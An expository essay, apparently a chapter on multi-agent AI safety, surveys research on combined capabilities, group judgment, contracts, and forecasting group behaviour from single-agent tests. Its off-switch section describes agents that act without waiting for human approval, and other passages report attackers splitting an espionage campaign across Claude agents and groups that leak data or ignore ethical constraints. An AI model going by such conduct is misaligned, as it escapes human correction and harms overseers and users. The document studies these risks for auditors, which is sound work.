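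Abilities can combine similarly. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes each agent by its capabilities and adds rules for what certain capabilities make possible together. Suppose one agent can read customer records, another can send email outside the company, and anyone who can do both can leak the records. Together the agents can leak the records, though neither can alone. The proof of the paper's main theorem uses an equally simple case, with two capabilities, one rule that requires both, and one forbidden result. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

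Checking a particular group is easy once we have the rules. The auditor pools the agents' capabilities, applies the rules until nothing new appears, and looks for anything forbidden. Spera gives an algorithm for this whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list. The same algorithm can quickly decide whether a set of capabilities is minimally unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but removing any one capability makes it safe. The auditor runs it on the whole set, then again with each capability removed in turn. Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, which cannot be right unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

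The main difficulty is knowing the rules, because nobody can list a dangerous combination they have not thought of. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using runs included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are common, though most are presumably harmless. Attackers already exploit harmful combinations. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) describes how a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

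### Consistent agents, inconsistent group

A group can also be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three agents review another agent's proposed action, and the rule is to approve it if and only if the user authorised it and it is reversible.

| | Authorised? | Reversible? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | No |
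| **Agent 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the rule correctly, but the majority verdicts contradict it. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first described in courts with several judges. An agent that reads the first two verdicts in a log and applies the rule would carry out an action the panel had refused.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to two or more members who judge at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "both are true". No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

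- **Universal domain:** it accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and logically consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's verdicts are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

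The table contains the proof for three agents. The verdict on a statement depends only on how many agents accept it, by anonymity and systematicity. Exactly two agents accept each of the statements "the user authorised it", "it is reversible" and "we should not approve it", so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them breaks the rule. Rejecting them also breaks it, because the group would then approve an action that it considers neither authorised nor reversible. A similar pattern of views exists for any larger odd number of agents. For an even number, a tie is enough, since a statement and its negation then have equal support.

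A designer has to give up one of the conditions, usually systematicity. The panel can vote only on the two premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case it approves the action here, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case it refuses. Giving a lead agent the final say gives up anonymity and makes the panel's verdicts only as good as that agent's judgement. Requiring unanimity gives up completeness, and the panel in the table would reach no verdict on anything. Universal domain is harder to give up deliberately. Majority verdicts are consistent if the agents can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, but a designer can seldom ensure this. An auditor should check which procedure the harness uses, and whether later agents see the conclusion or only the premises.

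Probabilities have the same problem. If one agent gives a delivery a 70% chance of arriving on time and another gives it a 50% chance of being late, each agent's own probabilities may be consistent, but the two combined add up to 120%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) tested 1,876 sets of related claims put together from four language models and found inconsistencies in 33% to 94% of cases. Moving the combined probabilities to the nearest consistent set by calculation solved the problem, but asking another model to combine the answers did not.

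### Agents that would wait if they were alone

An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), gives one reason an agent might be corrigible. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. It wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is, so it has a reason to wait: the human will usually block a harmful action. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough about what the human wants will prefer not to wait.

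*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) calculates how confident an agent must be before it is no longer willing to wait for a human's decision. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of acting follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent is willing to wait if and only if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

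They then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. This table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
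|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent is off, the other does better by waiting (0.49 instead of 0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, agent 1 does better by acting (0.41 instead of 0.39), and agent 2 then does better by acting too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both acting is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of definite choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone. Yet both agents expect to do better if both wait. They act because an agent that waits risks letting the human run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

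Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The human's decision then splits into two separate decisions, and whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options, so agent 1's preference does not change. More generally, if agent 2 is going to act, agent 1 should apply the single-agent test to the difference that its own action would make. In the advertising example, this difference is 0.4 times the first campaign's value minus 0.4 times the second's. Its variance is 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. Agent 1 expects a difference of 0.384, which is above the limit, so it does not wait.

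"Knife-edge", Agrawal and colleagues' term for the additive case, seems too strong. If the agents expected 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0.48 and −0.48, agent 1's expected difference would be 0.08, within the limit, and agent 1 would wait even if agent 2 acted. An auditor should worry most about agents that are confident, disagree strongly, and control actions that interfere with each other.

The remedy depends on the game. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence agents, which receive 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a credible assurance that the other agent will wait may be enough to get both to wait. In the advertising example, agent 1 would act even if it knew agent 2 was waiting, so the designer has to change the payoffs or remove the option of acting without approval.

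The model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and have a single human overseer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already covered simpler cases, including one in which an agent has to defend against an adversary. In all these models, an agent waits because it expects a better outcome from waiting. A language model that has learned to ask for approval as a habit may not follow the same logic.

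Experiments with language models show groups behaving worse than individuals. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 consultancy and software tasks. The groups achieved more of their business goals but followed ethical guidelines less well, partly because subagents with narrow tasks overlooked the wider constraints. These results do not directly test the theorems because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, no such study has established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

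### Contracts for agents with no exact specification

Nobody can write down exactly what a language model will do, so an auditor usually cannot prove that an agent keeps its guarantee. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a tool called AgentVerify that checks the code around the model and allows for any output, so nothing has to be proved about the model itself. The same approach applies to the budget example if the ledger also controls the payments, because the limit then holds whatever the agents try to do. It only works for harms that ordinary code can recognise.

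Developers can also enforce contracts while the agents run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns each contract into a small program that follows an agent's tool calls and blocks the first one that would break the contract irreparably. A contract might, for example, require approval before any refund and cap the amount. Liveness requirements, such as that an agent must eventually send a reply, are harder to enforce, because the program can only report at the end of the session that the agent never sent one.

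Xiao and colleagues describe their method as only a first step towards combining contracts. Two of these programs could each correctly enforce a limit of 60 and still let the agents spend 120 in total. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) goes further for agents that share a memory, proving that a safety property holds for the whole system if it holds on every agent's slice. This result suits rules we can check record by record, such as "no record contains a password", better than limits on a total spread over several slices.

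When an agent keeps its contract only most of the time, the contract can include a probability. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) requires an agent to get through a session without breaking a hard rule with probability at least p. With the same probability, the agent must recover from any serious lapse in its softer rules within a set number of steps. Developers often multiply the agents' probabilities to get a figure for the group, but this is correct only if the agents fail independently.

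Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the cases in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

Suppose two such agents each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks, but with a 90% overlap both fail on about 9.5%. If one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes, multiplying their failure rates makes the system look almost ten times safer than it is. If both agents have to succeed, multiplying their success rates makes the system look less reliable than it is, giving 81% when the true figure is about 89%. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the second agent is a safeguard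 or another step that can fail.

Adding up the agents' failure probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one fails, even if their failures aren't independent. If each of three agents succeeds 99% of the time, all three succeed at least 97% of the time. But for four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often agents fail together and calculating the worst case that fits the measurements. In one four-stage system, using more of these measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from about 25% to 41%.

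A more basic problem is that a measured probability applies only to conditions like those in the test, whereas Abadi and Lamport's guarantees cover any surroundings that satisfy the assumption, however unusual. An agent that fails on one permitted request in a thousand may look reliable, but another agent might send it that request every time. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose probabilistic contracts for a single agent and leave groups as an open problem, partly because checking a plan against a human's instructions does not certify the messages from other agents. They add that developers have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever the model changes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification research, found no general method for combining proofs about agents in arbitrary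 arrangements.

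## Predicting the group from tests on single agents

An auditor who cannot prove how an agent will behave can still measure its behaviour. A forecast based on these measurements is weaker than a proof, but it can show which option a group will probably settle on, or how many hostile agents it would take to change the group's choice.

For the flooded job queue, for example, a tester might measure the chance that an agent sends another request within a second when the system has rejected 90% of its recent ones. A set of such probabilities, one for each situation, is the agent's response function. The forecast then takes five steps:

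1. List everything the agent sees that could change its decision, such as the number of rejections and the number of jobs still waiting.
2. Put one agent in each of these situations many times, and record how often it acts in each way.
3. Replace every agent with a random draw from these probabilities. If the agent sent another request 70% of the time, its stand-in does so with probability 0.7.
4. Simulate a group of stand-ins, or calculate what it will do.
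5. Run the real group a few times and compare.

The last step doesn't make the others pointless, because stand-ins take almost no computing power to run. Once a few full runs have confirmed the forecast, the auditor can use stand-ins to try thousands of other group sizes and starting conditions. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that researchers who study human crowds rarely have this option, because they can seldom measure directly how a person responds to each social situation. With a language model, anyone can measure this by sending the same prompt 200 times.

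### One average for the whole group

Agents are easiest to forecast when they respond only to how many others hold each opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 such agents. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer. The experiments covered nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun rights versus gun control to cats versus dogs.

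Two numbers were enough to describe almost every response function. One, β, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and the other, h, measures its own preference for one of the opinions. To get from these numbers to the group, De Marzo and colleagues used mean-field theory, which physicists developed for magnets. It replaces all the separate influences on an agent with the average state of the group, then looks for averages that would sustain themselves. Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. When agents see a balance of m, their answers have an average balance of tanh[β(m + h)], where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The group can therefore stay where it is only if

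m = tanh[β(m + h)].

This table shows two invented agents that follow the majority equally strongly (β = 2). Both prefer A, the first mildly (h = 0.1) and the second more strongly (h = 0.3).

| Share of the group supporting A | Chance that the mild agent picks A | Chance that the stronger agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |

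If a group of mild agents starts evenly divided, support for A grows, because each agent picks A 60% of the time. If only 30% support A at the start, each agent picks A 23% of the time and support shrinks. The group ends up with about 96% supporting B, although every member would choose A if the others were evenly divided. The tipping point is about 40%. The stronger agents have no tipping point, and support for A ends above 99% wherever it starts.

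De Marzo and colleagues used the equation to predict which combinations of model and opinion pair could trap a group in this way. They tested the predictions on 20 random opinion pairs for each model, starting each group with 95% of its agents holding the opinion they did not favour. The predicted boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed with that opinion from those that returned to the favoured one. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma 3 27B agents, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model they tested and 30% for the ChatGPT model.

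They also predicted how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, it would take to tip a group. In one test with 50 ordinary agents, 35 stubborn ones moved the group from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex, and the group kept its new opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. Across models and opinions, the observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones.

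De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start. No human value is at stake when the opinions are about cats and dogs. The experiments show that a group can get stuck, but not how often it would get stuck on something harmful.

### Preferences that depend on memory

Most agents remember some of what has happened to them, and a preference may appear only once an agent has such memories. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each name a letter. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five rounds and does not know that it belongs to a group. With all four models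 tested, the whole group came to use the same letter.

When the only letters were Q and M, agents with empty memories chose them about equally often, yet the groups favoured one letter over the other. To find out why, the researchers measured how a Llama 3.1 70B agent chose after different histories. In the second round, it almost always repeated a letter that had matched and abandoned one that had not, whichever letter it was. In the third round, it treated the two letters differently. After failing to match with M and then with Q, it returned to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it returned to Q only 45% of the time.

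The chance of choosing M, averaged over the eight most likely histories, rose from 51% in the first round to 56% in the third. This small advantage grows because each M that an agent plays enters another agent's memory and makes that agent more likely to choose M. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the agents as individually unbiased, which is true of their first choice. But each agent already had the bias, and a tester could find it in a single agent by supplying the right memories.

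Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this to predict how a group would behave. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five rounds can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers read the probability of each word directly from the model instead of asking it repeatedly. They then simulated groups of stand-ins that chose words with these probabilities, and checked that these groups behaved like groups of real agents.

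The simulations covered four models and 11 pairs of words, many chosen because earlier research had linked them to social bias. Groups sometimes strengthened and sometimes reversed the preference that agents showed with an empty memory. For example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Agents on all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his". A simpler theory, which assumes that each agent has a fixed bias regardless of its memory, often made wrong predictions.

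The outcome also depended on the size of the group. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so mean-field theory alone can predict the result. The outcome became certain with as few as two agents for one combination of model and words, but only at around 10,000 for another. When a group is too small for the outcome to be certain, an auditor has to simulate many runs and report how often each outcome occurs.

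Baronchelli, who co-wrote both studies, summed up the second for his university, City St George's, with a physicists' motto, "more is different". The larger groups did behave differently, but he and his colleagues used the responses of one agent to work out how.

### Why the number of contacts matters

In the experiments described so far, every agent either saw the whole group or met partners at random. Agents on a social network see only what their own contacts do, and some have many more contacts than others. Baumann and Starnini tested whether this network structure affects the forecast, using 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model.

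The agents were in one of three kinds of network. Two were random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had hubs. Most of its agents had three to five contacts, but the best connected had as many as 155. At the start of each run, the researchers chose some agents at random to share the post. Any agent with a contact that had shared it was then told how many of its contacts had done so, and answered yes or no to sharing it too. An agent that answered no was asked again each time the number rose.

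Baumann and Starnini measured the response function separately, using the same prompt. They tested 147 different numbers of contacts between 1 and 155, and for each one, every possible number of those contacts sharing the post. They ran 200 queries for each combination, or about two million per post.

When an agent saw that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, it shared the post with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. So the fraction of contacts that have shared is not enough to predict the response. Their number is not enough either, because an agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts reached that point only after 12 to 18 had.

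The post mattered most for agents with few contacts. The last three columns of this table give the fraction of agents that must share the post at the start for it to reach half the network, calculated from the measured responses.

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 2 contacts has | Chance when 1 of 3 has | Start needed, sparse network | Start needed, denser network | Start needed, network with hubs |
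|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The first part of the calculation accounts for an agent's repeated chances to share. If an agent would say yes with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 when two have and 0.5 when three have, the chance that it has shared by the time three contacts have is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The second part is a version of mean-field theory for networks. It replaces the average opinion of the whole group with the chance that a randomly chosen contact has shared. That chance depends on the contact's own contacts, so it appears on both sides of an equation, as m did earlier.

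Baumann and Starnini then repeated the forecast without the number of contacts. They averaged the measured responses into a single curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts that had shared, and gave it to every agent. On the network with hubs, the forecast was badly wrong because the curve gave equal weight to every number of contacts that occurred. Agents with at least 10 contacts made up only 11% of the network but contributed 94% of the average. Well-connected agents share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have, so the curve made agents share far too readily. In this forecast, posts took over the network when at most 1% of agents started by sharing. With the full response function, the figure was between 4% and 13%.

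A forecast based on the average curve can also underestimate how far a post spreads. On the sparse network, the post about guns spreads because an agent with three contacts has an 82% chance of sharing it as soon as one of them does. The average curve puts that chance at 45%, so the forecast misses a cascade that reaches about 73% of the network.

Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts reduced the error overall but did not remove it. Using the response of an agent with 155 contacts for everyone, as a researcher who had tested only one large group might, was usually even less accurate. Every post spread across every network, even from the smallest start tried, when the researchers matched the fraction of contacts who were sharing, but posts hardly spread at all when they matched the number. This problem did not arise in De Marzo and colleagues' own experiments,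 where every agent saw everyone else.

An auditor cannot fix the average with a standard correction either, because the size of the error depends on where in the response function the differences lie. Posts whose responses varied equally with the number of contacts had errors that differed by a factor of about two. Averaging is harmless only when all agents have the same number of contacts.

With the full response function, the forecasts closely matched runs with real agents on all three networks. The exceptions were the police post and, to a lesser extent, the post about limiting migration, which spread slightly more easily than predicted. This is odd, because the measurements covered everything the agents saw. Measurement error may be the cause, since the standard error with 200 queries can be as high as 3.5 percentage points.

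Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected a close match. Their agents had no memory, gave only yes-or-no answers and saw the same prompt in the group as in the tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence that forecasts fail when they omit a relevant variable than that agents in everyday use are predictable. It used one small model and one prompt, and nobody has checked whether rewording the posts would change the results. Its networks were artificial and had few of the tightly knit circles of contacts found in real ones.

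### Agents with too many possible situations

Measuring an agent's behaviour in every situation soon becomes impractical. In Baumann and Starnini's study, the number of queries grew with the square of the largest number of contacts. Covering every possible memory takes even more queries. Flint and colleagues could measure all 1,365 memories because their agents chose between two words, but with ten words there would be about ten billion. A coding agent that reads messages from other agents can face far more situations than that.

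One alternative is to watch some groups and fit a simple response function to the agents' behaviour. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) did this with data from more than 10,000 groups. Typically, 32 agents with different personas or areas of expertise discussed a mathematical problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent received messages from some agents labelled friendly and others labelled unfriendly. The fitted function gives the chance that an agent takes each side in the next round, based on its persona, the question and its contacts' current positions.

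The researchers scored the function's predictions so that assuming every agent would keep its current opinion would score 50% for the next round. On questions it had not seen, the function scored between 75% and 86%. Given only the opinions at the start, it scored between 61% and 77% over the whole discussion. A version that used only the agent's persona and the question, without its contacts' opinions, did no better than chance for three of the four models.

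The approach also worked with newer models. In groups that mixed 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 with 32 running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the function scored about 80% for the next round and about 70% for the whole discussion. But even a perfect response function would not have predicted every group, because the same group often ended differently from run to run. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, contacts and question, and one run might end in a firm majority and another in a split. The fitted function was much better at forecasting how common each kind of outcome would be, usually to within a few percentage points. An auditor should state such forecasts as frequencies, for example that a group of this kind overturns its initial majority in one run out of ten.

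This method needs records of real groups, so it does not strictly predict the group from tests on single agents. It can still save an auditor a lot of work, because a function fitted to one kind of network also gave useful predictions for other kinds.

### Strategies written in advance

Another way to avoid the problem is to have the agent write down its own response function. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of a game and told them to favour either the group's interests or their own. Each model described a strategy in words, then translated it into a short program that played the game. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote 9,216 strategies in total.

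In one of the three games, each player can keep a point or put it into a pot, which doubles and is divided equally among all players. In another, a disaster happens unless enough players contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that can run out. Players do not communicate, and they learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

A program can play thousands of games without further calls to a model. The researchers ran every strategy on all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game, which gives its complete response function for such games. They also ran groups of up to 256 strategies. The results for small groups did not always hold in larger ones. With the shared resource, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four even when all the players were selfish, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every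 player was told to favour the group.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users. Each user chose a model and an attitude for their assistant, and tended to copy users whose assistants earned more. This table shows the assistants' final welfare, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
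| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, more than 80% of users had settled on selfish instructions, partly because contributors get less back in larger groups. A player who puts a point into the pot gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of a point in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these groups earn enough for other users to copy them.

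The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the assumptions about users. The researchers chose the copying rule instead of measuring it, and real users may stay with a familiar product even if another earns more. The strategies may also differ from what the same models would do if they made a new decision each round. That second problem disappears if a developer deploys the programs themselves, and an auditor can then read and test exactly what will run.

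### What aligning each agent leaves open

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) warn of groups whose behaviour "cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually". Their reasons are that a collection of aligned agents need not be aligned as a group, and that no environment will contain only aligned agents. They illustrate the second reason with a hundred fishing boats. After a warning about whales, 90 turn back and 10 carry on. The 10 return with a full catch while the others have nothing, and Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time.

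If they mean that nothing we learn from single agents can predict a group, the experiments above contradict them, at least for simple agents. De Marzo and colleagues predicted when groups would get stuck, and Flint and colleagues predicted groups that reversed their members' first preferences. Groups like these may be weakly emergent, meaning that someone has to simulate them to find out what they will do, but the simulation can use measurements from a single agent.

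Bariach and Law, however, write about aligning agents rather than measuring them. Calling an agent aligned usually means that it behaves well in a standard set of tests. The experiments support their view that we learn little about the group from such tests. The agents that preferred neither Q nor M would have passed a test for bias, and the mild agents in the earlier table would have passed a test for preferring A. De Marzo and colleagues predict the group from its members, but in the same paper they conclude that individual alignment gives "no guarantee" of collective alignment.

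The fishing example falls between these two readings. A tester could tell an agent that 10 of 100 boats ignored the last warning and made money, then measure how often the agent turns back. Repeating this for other numbers of boats would give a response function, which the tester could use to forecast whether restraint collapses. Asking the agent only whether it would turn back for whales would not show how its choice depends on what the other boats do.

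Their point about mixed environments is harder to answer. A forecast can include agents that break the rules, as De Marzo and colleagues showed with stubborn agents, but only if we know how many there are and how they behave, which nobody knows on an open platform. An auditor can still calculate how many such agents it would take to change the group's behaviour. In the naming game, the minority needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2% of the group to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A threshold of 2% would be a good reason not to deploy a group on an open platform, even if the auditor had no idea whether anyone would attack it.

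Bariach and Law want researchers to put as much effort into the conditions in which agents interact as into the agents themselves. Response functions could also help with that. Baumann and Starnini suggest measuring how agents respond when a platform shows them the number of contacts who have shared a post, the fraction who have, or neither. The platform's designers could then forecast how each display would affect the spread of posts before choosing one.

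## Running the group and choosing a baseline for comparison

An auditor who can neither prove nor predict what a group will do has to run it. Suppose five agents searching a program together find a certain security flaw in 80% of runs, while one agent searching alone finds it in 30%. If the five agents searched separately and their chances were independent, at least one would find the flaw in 83% of runs, because 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. The group therefore did better than one agent but slightly worse than five separate agents would, so its higher rate is not evidence that working together helped.

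The claim that a group does something its members do not has no definite meaning until we specify a baseline, which is what the members would have been doing instead.

### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What differs from the group | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone, with one member's information | Number of agents, computing, information and contact | Whether an ordinary single-agent test would have revealed the behaviour |
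| One agent with all the group's information | Nobody has to pass information on | What the group loses by dividing the information |
| The same number of agents without contact | Contact | What the interaction contributes |
| The same token budget, spent without a group | How the computing is organised | Whether a group is a good use of the computing |

Comparing a group with a single agent cannot explain why their behaviour differs, because too many things change at once. One of them is the number of agents, which can by itself produce what looks like group behaviour. For example, if each agent leaks a password in 2% of runs, at least one of 45 independent agents will leak it in about 60% of runs, even if they never exchange a message.

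Running the same agents without contact removes this effect. The auditor should run them rather than calculate the result from one agent's rate, because agents on the same model often fail together. If the 2% comes from one task in fifty on which every copy leaks the password, 45 separate agents will leak it on only 2% of tasks. A group that leaks on 60% of them then has a problem caused by contact. Removing contact also means giving each agent its own copy of any shared files and budgets. Some work can't be done without contact; a reviewer, for example, needs something to review. In that case the auditor can give the reviewer another agent's work from an earlier run, so that the input is realistic but the other agent cannot respond.

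One agent with all the information usually serves as an upper bound on the group's performance rather than a practical alternative to the group. A company may have divided the information for privacy or because it doesn't fit into one agent's context.

A single agent with the same token budget as the group could use it for one long attempt, or make ten short attempts and submit the best. The group might do better than the long attempt but worse than the best of the ten short ones.

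### 266 flaws against 21

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the 45 agents on the forum could look anywhere in the 15 projects. Anthropic compared them with a more common method, in which independent agents each search an assigned section of code. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million.

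| Measure | Cooperating agents | Independent agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws in core directories per million tokens | about 5 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |
| Flaws that the other method missed | 254 | 9 | 28 |

The cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens, which accounts for part of the difference. The independent agents also had instructions to stay in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories, and Anderson reads the result the same way. By the rounded figures, the cooperating agents still did slightly better, but that may be luck, because there was only one run of each method and a count of 21 could easily have been 16 or 26 in another run.

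This comparison may be unfair to the cooperating agents, because it counts all 27 million of their tokens, including those used outside the core directories. If they used half their tokens inside the core directories, they found about 10 flaws per million tokens there, three times the independent agents' rate. An auditor would need to know how many tokens they used in each directory to settle this.

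The cooperative search also found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, although Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. Adding the independent search to the cooperative one produced nine more flaws and used about 700,000 tokens for each, compared with about 100,000 for each of the 266 flaws that the cooperative search found.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there were. The cooperating agents found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%. If the roughly 130 flaws that the cooperating agents found in the core directories were also 57% of all the flaws there, the total was about 230. The true total is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the easy flaws first. The independent agents therefore still had flaws left to find, and might have found many more with 27 million tokens.

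None of these figures isolates what the forum contributed, because the independent agents lacked both contact with one another and a choice about where to look. The missing baseline is 45 agents with the same prompt, the same freedom and 27 million tokens, but no forum. If they found about as many different flaws as the agents with a forum, the freedom to choose where to look would explain the result. They might instead keep finding the same flaws, since copies of one model often make the same choices, and then the forum's main benefit would be to prevent duplicated work. The choice of model clearly mattered too, because cooperating agents running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

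Someone assessing the danger of real attacks should compare groups and single agents over the same number of hours, rather than the same number of tokens. Anderson expects real attacks to benefit more from cooperation than this search did. Agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond, and one agent can prompt another to check for a weakness that it would not have thought of.

### Facts that no agent holds alone

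Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ada and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ada's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Each agent therefore prefers Ada, three points to one, although together they know four points for Ben. Researchers who study human groups call this a hidden profile. The case for Ben is an example of synergy, information the agents have only jointly.

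Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind for each model, in which four agents discussed a decision about hiring, investment or buying property and then voted. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

The single agent's success shows that the models can weigh the facts once they have them, so the failure lies in the discussion. Either the agents do not mention what only they know, or the others give it too little weight. A tester could find out which by having the harness send every agent's facts to all the others before the vote. If accuracy then rose to almost 100%, the agents had not been mentioning their facts, but if it stayed low, they had been giving too little weight to what the others told them.

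The low scores look different against other baselines. If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would choose the better option in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%, so the weakest groups did worse than chance. But the shared facts in this test favour the worse option, so agents that voted without discussion would presumably choose it almost every time. Compared with that, a score of 17% could mean that discussion helped a little.

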